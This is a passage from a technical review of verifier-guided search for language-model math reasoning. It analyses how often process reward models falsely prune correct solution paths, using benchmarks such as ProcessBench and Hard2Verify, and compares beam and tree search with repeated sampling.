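The calculated benefit of a wide beam depends heavily on the verifier's errors being independent. If the verifier overrates one mistaken approach, and all seven dead candidates follow it and receive the same error, then either all of them outscore the viable candidate or none do. All seven outscore it 7.9 per cent of the time, so greedy search loses it less often than the 29 per cent calculated for independent errors. But keeping two or four prefixes leaves the loss at 7.9 per cent, compared with 13 and 3.5 per cent for independent errors.

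The scoring rule in Joo and Klabjan's experiments makes shared errors likely. Each prefix's score is the average of its step scores, so all continuations of one prefix share every step score but the last. If the PRM overrates an early step, that error raises the scores of all continuations and remains in the average at later depths. The descendants of that step can then fill the beam. In the theory, each candidate instead gets an independent error at every step.

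Their assumption that noise falls with depth is better supported. Cinquin and colleagues found that a PRM's score correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.37 ten steps before the end of a solution and about 0.5 near the end. In the diffusion model, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.54 for almost fully masked texts to 0.77 for nearly complete ones.

If noise falls with depth, the chance of failure changes from step to step. Halving σ without changing the true gap turns a 2σ gap into a 4σ gap, and the bound for seven dead candidates drops from 7.4 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Most losses would then occur early, and survival could level off instead of shrinking by the same factor at every step. Joo and Klabjan say in their abstract that dead prefixes become more likely to receive misleadingly high scores as depth increases. But under their noise assumption, if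 the gap and the mix of candidates stay the same, the risk at each step falls and only the accumulated risk grows.

### Keeping prefixes that differ

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, *maximin search*, tries to avoid filling the beam with prefixes that share the same error. It chooses the set of prefixes with the highest value of

sum of scores − B × √(sum of all pairwise similarities).

The similarity of two prefixes is 1 if the PRM represents them identically and lower otherwise. The sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each prefix's similarity of 1 to itself. B measures how large the verifier's errors may be. If similar prefixes have similar errors, the subtracted term is the largest total error the set could have, so the method maximises the lowest total true value the set could have given its scores.

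Suppose the beam holds two candidates, and three candidates score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.85. The top two are near-copies with a similarity of 1, and the third has a similarity of 0.6 to each. Ordinary beam search keeps the near-copies. With B = 0.3, the near-copies' penalized total is 1.79 − 0.3 × √4 = 1.19, and the total for the first and third is 1.75 − 0.3 × √3.2 = 1.21. Maximin search therefore keeps the first and third, the more varied pair. With B = 0.1, it would keep the near-copies.

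Finding the best set exactly takes a lot of computation, so the program builds good sets greedily and improves them by swapping prefixes. The true errors are unknown during a search, so it estimates B from how much the step scores vary within each solution. Joo and Klabjan prove that if a beam contains only dead prefixes that are similar to each other, and a dissimilar viable prefix scores just below the cutoff, that beam is not the best choice under the new rule. The best choice may still contain no viable prefix, because a dissimilar dead prefix could be chosen instead.

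The experiments used two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, both guided by the Skywork o1-PRM-1.5B. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder problems) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions (30 problems each). The search kept 4 or 16 prefixes and generated 4 continuations of each, making 16 or 64 candidates. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy of ordinary PRM-guided beam search, then that of maximin search.

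| Benchmark | Qwen, 16 candidates | Qwen, 64 candidates | Phi, 16 candidates | Phi, 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.4 → 88.9 | 87.5 → 89.3 | 88.9 → 89.8 | 91.4 → 91.2 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 → 76.8 | 76.6 → 78.8 | 63.2 → 63.8 | 66.4 → 70.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.9 → 16.7 | 15.6 → 16.7 | 4.4 → 8.9 | 7.8 → 8.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 → 15.6 | 17.8 → 17.8 | 2.2 → 2.2 | 6.7 → 7.8 |

Maximin search had the best result against five other methods, including best-of-N, in 14 of the 16 settings, though it tied for first in four of the 14. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17 to 35 per cent over ordinary PRM-guided beam search, but the accuracies in the table give smaller averages, from 3 per cent for Qwen with 64 candidates to 28 per cent for Qwen with 16. Most of that 28 per cent comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 8.9 to 16.7 per cent. This is a relative gain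 of 88 per cent, but only two or three more problems out of 30. The average absolute gain over all 16 settings is about two percentage points. The largest gain on MATH-500 is 4.4 points, or 22 more problems out of 500.

The new selection rule added only about 0.3 per cent to the running time and made the search less sensitive to noise. On 100 MATH-500 problems, adding random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM's scores lowered accuracy by a relative 12.7 per cent for ordinary PRM-guided beam search and 1.4 per cent for maximin search. But these added errors were independent, whereas the method is based on the idea that similar prefixes share errors. A more direct test would add the same error to groups of similar prefixes and count how often each method pruned its last viable prefix.

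## Measured false-prune rates of verifiers for language-model reasoning

Several benchmarks measure how often verifiers accept mathematical reasoning that experts consider correct. These figures give rough estimates of the false-prune rate, which can be compared with the limits derived earlier.

### Correct solutions in ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by open language models to mathematics problems, from school exercises (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, or judged that it had none, and a verifier has to do the same. The verifier's accuracy on the fully correct solutions is the share in which it flags no step. This is a path-survival rate, because a search that deleted a solution at the first flagged step would keep exactly that share of correct solutions.

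If a share A of correct solutions passes and each has n steps, a constant false-prune rate must satisfy (1 − α)ⁿ = A. Therefore

α = 1 − A^(1/n).

A verifier that passes 90 per cent of correct eight-step solutions has a false-prune rate of about 1.3 per cent per step. At that rate, 52 per cent of correct paths would survive 50 checks.

The next table applies the formula to OlympiadBench, where correct solutions average 8.7 steps. The models marked "judge" are general language models prompted to find the first error, and the others are process reward models (PRMs). Xie and colleagues report the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and Zheng and colleagues report the rest.

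| Verifier | Correct solutions passed | First error located in flawed solutions | Implied rate per step | Survival over 20 checks | Survival over 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (judge) | 95.6% | 80.2% | 0.5% | 90% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (judge) | 92.6% | 38.7% | 0.9% | 84% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 87.3% | 35.7% | 1.5% | 73% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 85.5% | 55.7% | 1.8% | 70% | 41% |
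| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 71.1% | 15.0% | 3.8% | 46% | 14% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 58.4% | 45.8% | 6.0% | 29% | 5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 31.9% | 17.9% | 12% | 7% | 0.1% |

The critical rate for half of all paths to survive is 3.4 per cent over 20 checks and 1.4 per cent over 50. The first two judges meet both limits. The two best PRMs meet the first and narrowly miss the second, while Math-Shepherd narrowly misses the first. Only o1-mini's estimated rate meets the 0.53 per cent limit for 90 per cent survival over 20 checks, and its true rate may be higher. It rejected about 15 of 339 correct solutions, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 per cent per step.

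A high pass rate can also come from leniency. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model for programming, passed 99.1 per cent of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but located the first error in only 2.1 per cent of the flawed ones. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that detecting errors is generally harder than recognising correct solutions. A verifier that flags the wrong step in a flawed solution gets no credit, so miss rates cannot be calculated from the figures for located errors.

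The false-prune rate also depends heavily on the problems. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B passed 99.0 per cent of correct solutions in GSM8K and 43.1 per cent in OlympiadBench. This implies false-prune rates of 0.2 and 9.2 per cent per step, so about 91 per cent of correct paths would survive 50 checks at the first rate and fewer than 1 per cent at the second. A rate measured on school mathematics is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on olympiad problems.

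### Benchmarks that label every step

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by using GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions. Its 6,216 test cases average 13.4 steps, and every step is labeled, so researchers can directly measure the share of correct steps that a verifier rejects.

| Verifier | Correct steps rejected | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 4.5% | 21.2% |
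| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 5.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemini-2-thinking | 11.0% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 58.2% |
| ReasonEval-34B | 20.9% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-7B | 69.9% | 79.7% |

All six rates are above the 3.4 per cent limit for 20 checks, but they probably overstate the risk to a correct path. In an average test case, the first error comes at about step 8 and only two steps are wrong, so four or five of the steps labelled correct come after an error. A verifier may reject those steps because they build on that error. GPT-4o scored 99.2 out of 100 on the 165 test cases without inserted errors, which suggests that most of its false rejections occurred in flawed solutions.

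Song and colleagues also used several PRMs to choose the best of eight complete answers. How well a PRM judged steps was almost unrelated to how well it chose answers (rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd had the lowest step score of the seven PRMs they compared but the second-best result at choosing answers. Good best-of-N results are therefore weak evidence of a low false-prune rate.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used harder material: 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and counted any step that rests on an earlier error as wrong. The results show how many correct steps a verifier accepts and how many fully correct solutions pass with every step accepted. Comparing the two tests whether the verifier's errors are independent. The third column below shows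 the pass rate that independent errors would produce over 9.3 steps, the average length of all the solutions.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Expected pass rate if independent | Correct solutions passed | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 79% | 97.6% | 43.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 59% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 58% | 85.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 31% | 81.0% | 78.6% |
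| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 36% | 55.6% | 22.1% |

All five verifiers pass more correct solutions than they would if their errors were independent. Correct solutions may be shorter than average, but they would need fewer than three steps to explain GPT-5's result. False rejections must therefore cluster in certain solutions, or fall mostly on the correct steps of flawed ones. GPT-5 rejects 5.6 per cent of correct steps overall, but its pass rate on correct solutions implies only 1.6 per cent per step. The second figure is the better guide to path survival, but it is imprecise because the percentages correspond to only 42 fully correct solutions, of which GPT-5 rejected six.

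The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 52 per cent of the same correct solutions when the prompt requested only the position of the first error, and 81 per cent when it requested a verdict on every step. For gpt-oss-20B, the figures were 52 and 90 per cent. The effect was smaller for GPT-5, at 79 and 86 per cent, and reversed for GPT-5-Mini. ProcessBench requests only the position of the first error, so some of its judges might reject fewer correct solutions if they had to give a verdict on every step.

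The false-rejection rate also depends on which model wrote the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 7 per cent of the correct steps in its own solutions but 15 per cent of those in GPT-5's.

### Judges of complete proofs

In most newer tests, the verifier gives one verdict on a whole proof. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. In their comparison on one of three datasets, one of the open models, GPT-OSS-120B, rejected the smallest share of correct proofs, 14 per cent. It read each proof twelve times under eight different prompts and accepted it if at least eight readings were favourable.

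The small models accepted flawed proofs more often than the frontier models did, by an average of 13.3 percentage points, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. A verifier that catches more errors may therefore still prune correct branches about as often.

Strict instructions made false rejections more common. With prompts written to catch errors, GPT-OSS-120B rejected up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs. A different prompt, which enforced step-by-step marking, made models in general more likely to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working this way may overlook how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent local inconsistency. The problem could be worse in a search, because the later steps that would resolve the inconsistency do not exist yet.

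If a judge rejected 14 per cent of correct work at each of 20 checks, instead of once at the end, 5 per cent of correct paths would survive.

Verifiers also wrongly reject research-level proofs. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a judge that accepted a proof only if every step passed tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that a human reader would consider insignificant. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that caught all 10 invalid proofs in a test but passed only 8 of the 11 valid ones. Unstated conventions of the field caused the three false rejections. With only 11 valid proofs, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 94 per cent.

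The simpler judges in that test rejected some of the same valid proofs in all three trials, so asking again would not have helped. Such an error can affect every correct solution to a problem. For example, one task in *QEDBENCH* (2026) asks for a proof of a statement that is partly false. The right response is a counterexample, and language-model judges marked solvers down for giving one.

### What the conversion leaves out

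Experts found a wrong step in 161 of 500 OlympiadBench solutions that reached the right final answer. If only the answer matters, the partial solutions on those 161 paths were viable despite the errors, and a verifier that is good at finding errors will wrongly prune most of those paths. Suppose o1-mini flags 80 per cent of the 161 solutions, about the share of first errors it located in flawed solutions generally. It would then pass 71 per cent of the 500 solutions, compared with 95.6 per cent of the fully correct ones, and its implied false-prune rate would be 3.8 per cent per step instead of 0.5 per cent. The 0.5 per cent rate applies only if a valid solution must be free of errors.

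PRMBench's error labels also differ from viability because they include redundant steps, which waste space but do not prevent a solution.

Judges in ProcessBench also read the complete solution, so a later step may make them more likely to accept an earlier one. A verifier used in search must judge an unfinished solution. PRMs score each step using only the text up to that point, so their measured rates are more relevant to search, although their scores are less reliable far from the answer.

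The extrapolation from 9 steps to 50 is uncertain because errors cluster by problem. If o1-mini rejected correct solutions to the same 4.4 per cent of problems whatever their length, about 96 per cent of 50-step paths would survive, rather than 77 per cent. But longer solutions usually belong to harder problems, where verifiers make more false rejections. Solution lengths also vary within each benchmark, so using the average makes the calculated per-step rate slightly too low.

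Some verifiers have dependent errors by design. The verifier in *GPRM* (2026) reads its earlier verdicts before judging each new step, so one false rejection could lead to others. This does no further harm under hard pruning, because the first rejection already ends the path, but it would affect a search that averages scores over several steps.

The benchmark solutions may be easier to judge than the states in a real search. Zheng and colleagues dropped about 30 per cent of the solutions they annotated because too few experts agreed on the first error. Verifiers probably reject correct steps more often when experts disagree about them. The figures come from 2024 to early 2026 and do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

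These benchmarks usually report an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy on flawed ones, and their cutoffs were not chosen to protect correct paths. For the Skywork models, Zheng and colleagues used the cutoff with the best F1 on GSM8K. Choosing the cutoff on OlympiadBench itself raised the share of correct solutions that the 7B model passed from 31.9 to 48.1 per cent. The share of first errors it located also rose, from 17.9 to 18.9 per cent, probably because it less often flagged a correct step before reaching the real error. Even this cutoff implies a false-prune rate of 8 per cent per step.

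A verifier's F1 can improve while its false-prune rate rises. *GPRM* lists scores for another verifier, R-PRM-7B, before and after a round of training on pairs of better and worse outputs. Average F1 rose from 65.2 to 70.4, but the share of correct OlympiadBench solutions that the verifier passed fell from 77.3 to 67.8 per cent. The implied false-prune rate per step rose from 2.9 to 4.4 per cent, which would reduce a correct branch's chance of surviving 20 checks from 55 to 41 per cent.

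Training objectives can have the same weakness. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier on proofs whose labels come partly from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Part of the reward depends on the fraction of correct steps that the verifier accepts. A verifier that rejects one step in every correct ten-step proof would accept 0.9 of the steps, but a search with hard pruning would lose all of those proofs.

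### Where false rejections enter the training data

Some false rejections probably come from the sampled hard labels described earlier, which mark a correct step as wrong if none of the labelling model's eight continuations reaches the right answer.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with the expert labels in ProcessBench. It also sampled 16 full solutions to each problem to estimate how often the labelling model could solve it. Labels that placed the first error too early, and so marked a correct step as wrong, came mostly from problems the model seldom solved. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that placed the first error too late came mostly from problems it usually solved, where it could often correct a wrong step and still reach the answer.

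Their correction has two main parts. For flawed solutions, they keep only problems that the labelling model solves often enough. They then adjust the labels of steps shortly before the first apparent error. Each new label is the share of continuations that succeed divided by the model's overall success rate on the problem, capped at 1. If three of eight continuations succeed and the model solves the problem half the time, the label rises from 0.375 to 0.75.

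The division cannot help a correct step from which all eight continuations fail, because zero divided by any success rate is still zero. Choosing easier problems makes this outcome rarer. If each continuation from a correct step succeeds with probability 0.25, all eight fail 10 per cent of the time, but at 0.75 they all fail about once in 65,000 cases. However, the hardest problems then contribute few examples of errors to the training data, and verifiers make the most false rejections on hard problems.

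Ding and colleagues report that their method raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. Zheng and colleagues found the same 19.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as a judge, without any PRM training, so the improvement probably reflects PRM training as a whole and not just cleaner labels. F1 alone also does not show how much of the improvement came from fewer false rejections.

Xie and colleagues measured the noise by comparing the hard labels with human labels for individual steps. With seven models writing the continuations, the two agreed only 61 to 66.5 per cent of the time. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) likewise found that sampled scores barely distinguished correct steps from wrong ones, and a PRM trained on such scores had an average F1 of 27.7 on ProcessBench.

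The first stage of Xie and colleagues' remedy addresses wrong steps with good labels. It treats self-corrected continuations as failures, which raised agreement with human labels to between 67 and 71 per cent. The second stage is meant for the remaining errors, especially correct steps with bad labels. A PRM trained on the data scores every step, and its score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a set threshold. Training then repeats on the revised data. If the threshold were 0.5, a correct step with a label of 0 and a score of 0.8 would get the new label 0.8.

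The next table shows the effect on OlympiadBench, along with the average F1 over all four parts of ProcessBench.

| Training labels | First errors located | Correct solutions passed | Implied rate per step | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 12.6% | 60.1% | 5.7% | 30.4 |
| After the first stage | 22.5% | 61.2% | 5.5% | 44.3 |
| After both stages | 35.8% | 60.5% | 5.6% | 57.4 |

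F1 nearly doubled, but almost all of the gain came from finding more errors, and the false-prune rate on OlympiadBench hardly changed. On Omni-MATH, the share of correct solutions that passed rose from 54.6 to 61.9 per cent, which lowers the implied false-prune rate from 7.8 to 6.3 per cent per step. This is still nearly twice the highest rate that would keep half of all correct paths through 20 checks.

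Verifiers trained with other kinds of supervision have had lower false-prune rates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels, passed 87.3 per cent of correct OlympiadBench solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose developers used a large language model to filter the sampled labels, passed 85.5 per cent. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the labels, because Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had about 1.5 million training samples and the models of Xie and colleagues had 128,000.

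## Whether verifier-guided search finds more solutions than plain sampling

The benchmark error rates imply that many verifiers would prune most correct paths in a long search. But a verifier also saves computation, because the search stops extending prefixes that seem unable to lead to a correct solution. To see whether the saving outweighs the loss, researchers compare guided search with *repeated sampling*, in which a model writes complete solutions independently, without pruning.

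### An early lead that disappears

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares verifier-guided search with plain sampling, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on problems from GSM8K and MATH. The beam search kept the best b prefixes and generated eight continuations of each. It ranked the continuations with either a PRM or an *outcome value model* (OVM), which estimates the chance that a prefix will end in a correct answer.

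They measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution, which doesn't depend on how a final answer is chosen. They compared a beam of width b, which produces b finished solutions, with b independent samples.

Guided search did better when each method produced one solution, leading by over 20 percentage points on GSM8K with the PRM. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 samples and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the OVM-guided search at 4 samples and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows guided search's lead in percentage points for DeepSeekMath, with negative numbers where repeated sampling did better.

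| MATH problems | OVM, 1 sample | OVM, 32 samples | PRM, 1 sample | PRM, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
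| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At 32 finished solutions per method, guided search finds fewer correct solutions than repeated sampling, even though it generates roughly eight times as much text. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions favours guided search because it writes eight candidate steps for each one it keeps.

Verifier errors that repeat would produce this kind of crossover. Suppose a model solves each problem in some group with probability 0.1 per attempt, while guided search solves 60 per cent of the group and always fails on the rest. Repeated sampling solves 10 per cent of the group with one attempt, overtakes guided search at nine attempts, with 61 per cent, and reaches 97 per cent with 32. Unlike guided search in this example, the real searches improved as the beam widened, but more slowly than repeated sampling.

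The deficit at 32 samples was generally larger on harder problems. This is less expected. Repeated sampling needs many attempts when correct solutions are rare, so search should be most useful on those problems.

### Where the searches lost the solution

Yu and colleagues examined OVM-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates. They separated the searches that had no viable prefix to keep from those that discarded every viable one. They counted a prefix as viable if at least one of its completions reached the right answer, using 4 completions per prefix on GSM8K and 16 on MATH.

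Discarding every viable prefix accounted for 84 to 89 per cent of the failures on GSM8K, 77 to 80 per cent on MATH and 81 to 84 per cent on the levels left out of training. Most false prunes in a beam search are harmless, but these left the search with no viable prefix. The figures are therefore more direct evidence of damage than benchmark error rates are, although they cover only failed searches and don't include a false-prune rate per state.

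The viability test was easy to pass. Each step had 64 candidates with 16 completions each, for a total of 1,024 attempts. If the model solved a problem only once in a thousand tries, the test would still find a "viable" prefix about 64 per cent of the time. The test also counted completions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The search would probably have struggled to finish some of the discarded prefixes anyway.

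Yu and colleagues also compared the learned verifiers, at the first step only and with up to 256 candidates, with an oracle that always keeps a viable prefix if there is one. With more candidates, the oracle did better because more problems had at least one viable prefix, while the learned verifiers improved slightly, levelled off or got worse. Keeping more prefixes narrowed the gap, but it was still considerable when the search kept 16. Since this was the first check, none of the gap came from errors compounding over several steps.

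Another test suggests that the errors were not independent. It replaced the top eight prefixes with prefixes drawn at random, with somewhat better odds for higher scores. At the setting where this preference was weakest, the best-scored prefix has at most 11 per cent more weight than the worst, if scores lie between 0 and 1. This nearly random draw kept a viable prefix more often than the OVM's ranking did, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both sets of problems left out of training.

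If 8 of 64 candidates are viable, choosing 8 at random keeps at least one of them 68 per cent of the time. A verifier with informative scores and independent errors would do better. So either the verifier scored viable prefixes below dead ones on some problems, or it made the same errors on similar prefixes, which then filled the beam together. A random draw also keeps more dead prefixes, so its advantage at a single step may not carry over to a whole search.

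### When the program must give one answer

Cinquin and colleagues compared methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems by the accuracy of a single final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored them.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated | Runs that reached an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, ranked by last-step score | 72.7% | 82 million | 98.2% |
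| Beam search, keeping 4 of 24 candidates | 71.9% | 210 million | 96.5% |
| Greedy search, keeping 1 of 6 candidates | 71.6% | 56 million | 97.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million | 97.8% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million | 52.7% |

Beam search generated about two and a half times as many tokens as best-of-8, but the 0.8-point difference between their scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Greedy search generated about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and scored 1.1 points lower.

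False prunes don't explain the 46.0 per cent for greedy best-first search, because this method uses soft ordering. It always extends the highest-scoring prefix and never deletes the others. Its main problem was that only 52.7 per cent of its runs reached an answer. It probably kept returning to short prefixes that scored higher than longer ones. Its solutions averaged 5.3 steps, compared with 9.7 for best-of-8. Dividing 46.0 by 52.7 suggests that about 87 per cent of the runs that reached an answer were correct, though these were probably on the easier problems.

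Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly follows a path through the tree, scores where it leads and updates the average score of each state along the way. It trails best-of-8 overall only because of one problem set, MMLU-STEM, on which it scored 31.7 per cent and best-of-8 scored 74.0. Over the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0 per cent and best-of-8 averaged 72.6, though tree search generated eleven times as many tokens.

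Mistakes in choosing among finished solutions also lower accuracy. At least one of the eight samples was correct 79.8 per cent of the time, but best-of-8, which does no pruning, scored 7.1 points lower because it sometimes chose a wrong solution. Beam search also chooses among finished solutions after pruning, and one cannot tell from its accuracy which step did more harm. The two methods may also differ on hard problems in ways the average does not reflect. On AIME 2024, this beam search solved 30.0 per cent of problems and best-of-8 solved 16.7 per cent, but that is a difference of four problems, and best-of-8 was 2.3 points ahead on OlympiadBench.

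### Why early scores are less reliable

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the weak results to the PRM. Its scores are a poorer guide early in a solution, as the fall in correlation from about 0.5 to 0.37 showed. The correlation was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the PRM's training problems, than on the other sets, but this difference disappeared about 30 steps before the end.

The decline does not necessarily mean a higher false-prune rate, because the model can still make a mistake after a viable prefix. Suppose 90 per cent of prefixes are viable at some early step and the model completes 80 per cent of those correctly. A perfect judge of viability would then have a correlation of only 0.53 with the final result, compared with 1 at the end. The sample also changes with distance from the end. Solutions averaged 9.7 steps, so only the longer ones have a prefix ten steps before the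 end, and those probably belong to harder problems.

Yu and colleagues avoid the first difficulty by testing whether the search kept a viable prefix. They had the model complete each prefix once, and used the verifier's score for the completed solution in place of its score for the prefix. This raised the share of steps at which the search kept a viable prefix by 1.7 percentage points on MATH and 6.0 percentage points on the level 4 problems left out of training. A single completion is a noisy guide to what a prefix could lead to, so the verifier's direct score for the prefix must have been an even less reliable guide.

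### A plateau with another cause

A search can also get worse with a larger budget because it allocates the budget badly. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) studied Monte Carlo tree search in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero. Llama2-7B wrote the steps, and a value network trained on its completed solutions scored the states. The researchers increased the budget by allowing wider and deeper trees and more *simulations*, each of which goes from the root to an unexpanded state.

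| Method | GSM8K, small | GSM8K, medium | GSM8K, large | Game of 24, small | Game of 24, medium | Game of 24, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style search | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Revised search | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The AlphaZero-style search did worse with the large budget than with the medium one, while the revised search kept improving. Both searches used the same language model and value network. The AlphaZero-style search concentrated its simulations on a few steps and neglected alternatives that might have been better.

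The main change was *sequential halving*. The program gives each candidate step at the root the same small number of simulations, drops the worse half, and repeats with more simulations per step until one remains. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, for example, it tries all eight once, then the best four twice more, then the best two four more times. In a separate test on GSM8K, the revised search reached 60.1 per cent, and removing sequential halving lowered this by 4.7 points.

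The improvement came from gathering evidence evenly before each decision, not from avoiding irreversible decisions, since sequential halving is a form of hard pruning. The plateau therefore does not show that the value network had reached its limit.

Tree search also beat best-of-32 here, with fewer tokens. On GSM8K, best-of-32 scored 53.4 per cent with 3,500 tokens per problem, while the AlphaZero-style search scored 56.0 per cent with at most 2,000. In the Game of 24, best-of-32 scored 54.1 per cent with 2,500 tokens, and the search scored 74.4 per cent with at most 2,000. Guided search can help most on problems like the Game of 24, because a solution has only three arithmetic steps, which leaves few chances for a false prune, and one bad step often makes the whole attempt worthless.

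### What a better verifier changes

The newest results suggest that beam search benefits much more from a better verifier than best-of-N does. Gan and colleagues trained their verifier, Reasoning State Propagation, on human step labels and on whether complete solutions were correct, using the formula with "break" and "repair" probabilities described earlier. They tested it and several other verifiers on Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to MATH-500 problems. This small model solves 65.8 per cent of the problems with a single sample.

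The beam search in the table kept 4 of 48 candidates at each step. The best-of-N figures are averages over five values of N from 8 to 128. The mean N is about 50, so the two methods produced roughly similar amounts of text. The second column gives each verifier's average F1 on ProcessBench, which tests how well a verifier finds the first error.

| Verifier | Finding errors (F1) | Best-of-N | Beam search |
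|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning State Propagation | 65.8 | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.5 | 79.9% | 75.8% |
| Same two kinds of labels, no propagation | 61.5 | 78.8% | 75.6% |
| OVM | 37.6 | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Same two kinds of labels, errors treated as permanent | 46.3 | 78.6% | 69.9% |
| Human step labels only | 56.6 | 76.0% | 61.4% |

The table omits a seventh verifier, which did no better than a single sample with either method. Across the six verifiers shown, best-of-N results differ by 3.9 points and beam-search results by 18.4. Only Reasoning State Propagation did better in beam search than in best-of-N. A verifier that helps choose among finished solutions can still do harm inside a search. The verifier trained only on human step labels improved results by about ten points when it ranked finished solutions, but beam search with it did worse than a single unguided sample.

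How well a verifier finds errors does not predict how well it guides a search either. The OVM had the lowest F1 but beat the verifier trained on human step labels by 13.5 points in beam search. It learns from final outcomes, which reflect viability better than step correctness does. Allowing for repair also helped. When Gan and colleagues fixed their verifier's repair probability at zero, accuracy fell by 3.3 points in beam search and 0.8 in best-of-N. Extra false prunes are a likely cause, because a verifier that treats errors as permanent gives low scores to prefixes the model could still fix.

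These gains come from a small generator, and the top beam-search and best-of-N results are almost equal, at 79.8 and 79.9 per cent. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports a more impressive result, in which Qwen2.5-3B guided by a PRM was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of mathematics problems. But this compares a small model with a large one, and the small model might also have gained a lot from an equal budget of independent samples.

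Repeated sampling also has limits, especially when every attempt starts with the same unpromising idea. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini tried to write formal proofs in Lean. It solved only 17.7 per cent of one group of problems with 50 attempts at each, and the last 40 attempts added just three solutions. The paper proposes a tree search in which a language model reasons about which partial proof to pursue, instead of scoring each one numerically.

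### Models that backtrack in their own text

A reasoning model can notice a mistake in the middle of a long answer and restart from an earlier point. Because the model does some of the search itself, pruning with an external verifier adds less. The model's ability to recover also makes more states viable, since a prefix that contains an error may still lead to a solution.

Even ordinary models can recover from some errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in partly written solutions and let models continue. Every model corrected some of them, but in one version of the test, the success rate fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points, excluding the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A planted error therefore makes success much less likely but does not always make the prefix dead.

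Wider beams have not helped reasoning models much. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply once the beam held more than two candidates. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B levelled off or declined. The effect of widening the beam could depend on how the search scores its candidates, as it did when Dalal and colleagues compared PRM scores with a model's own confidence.

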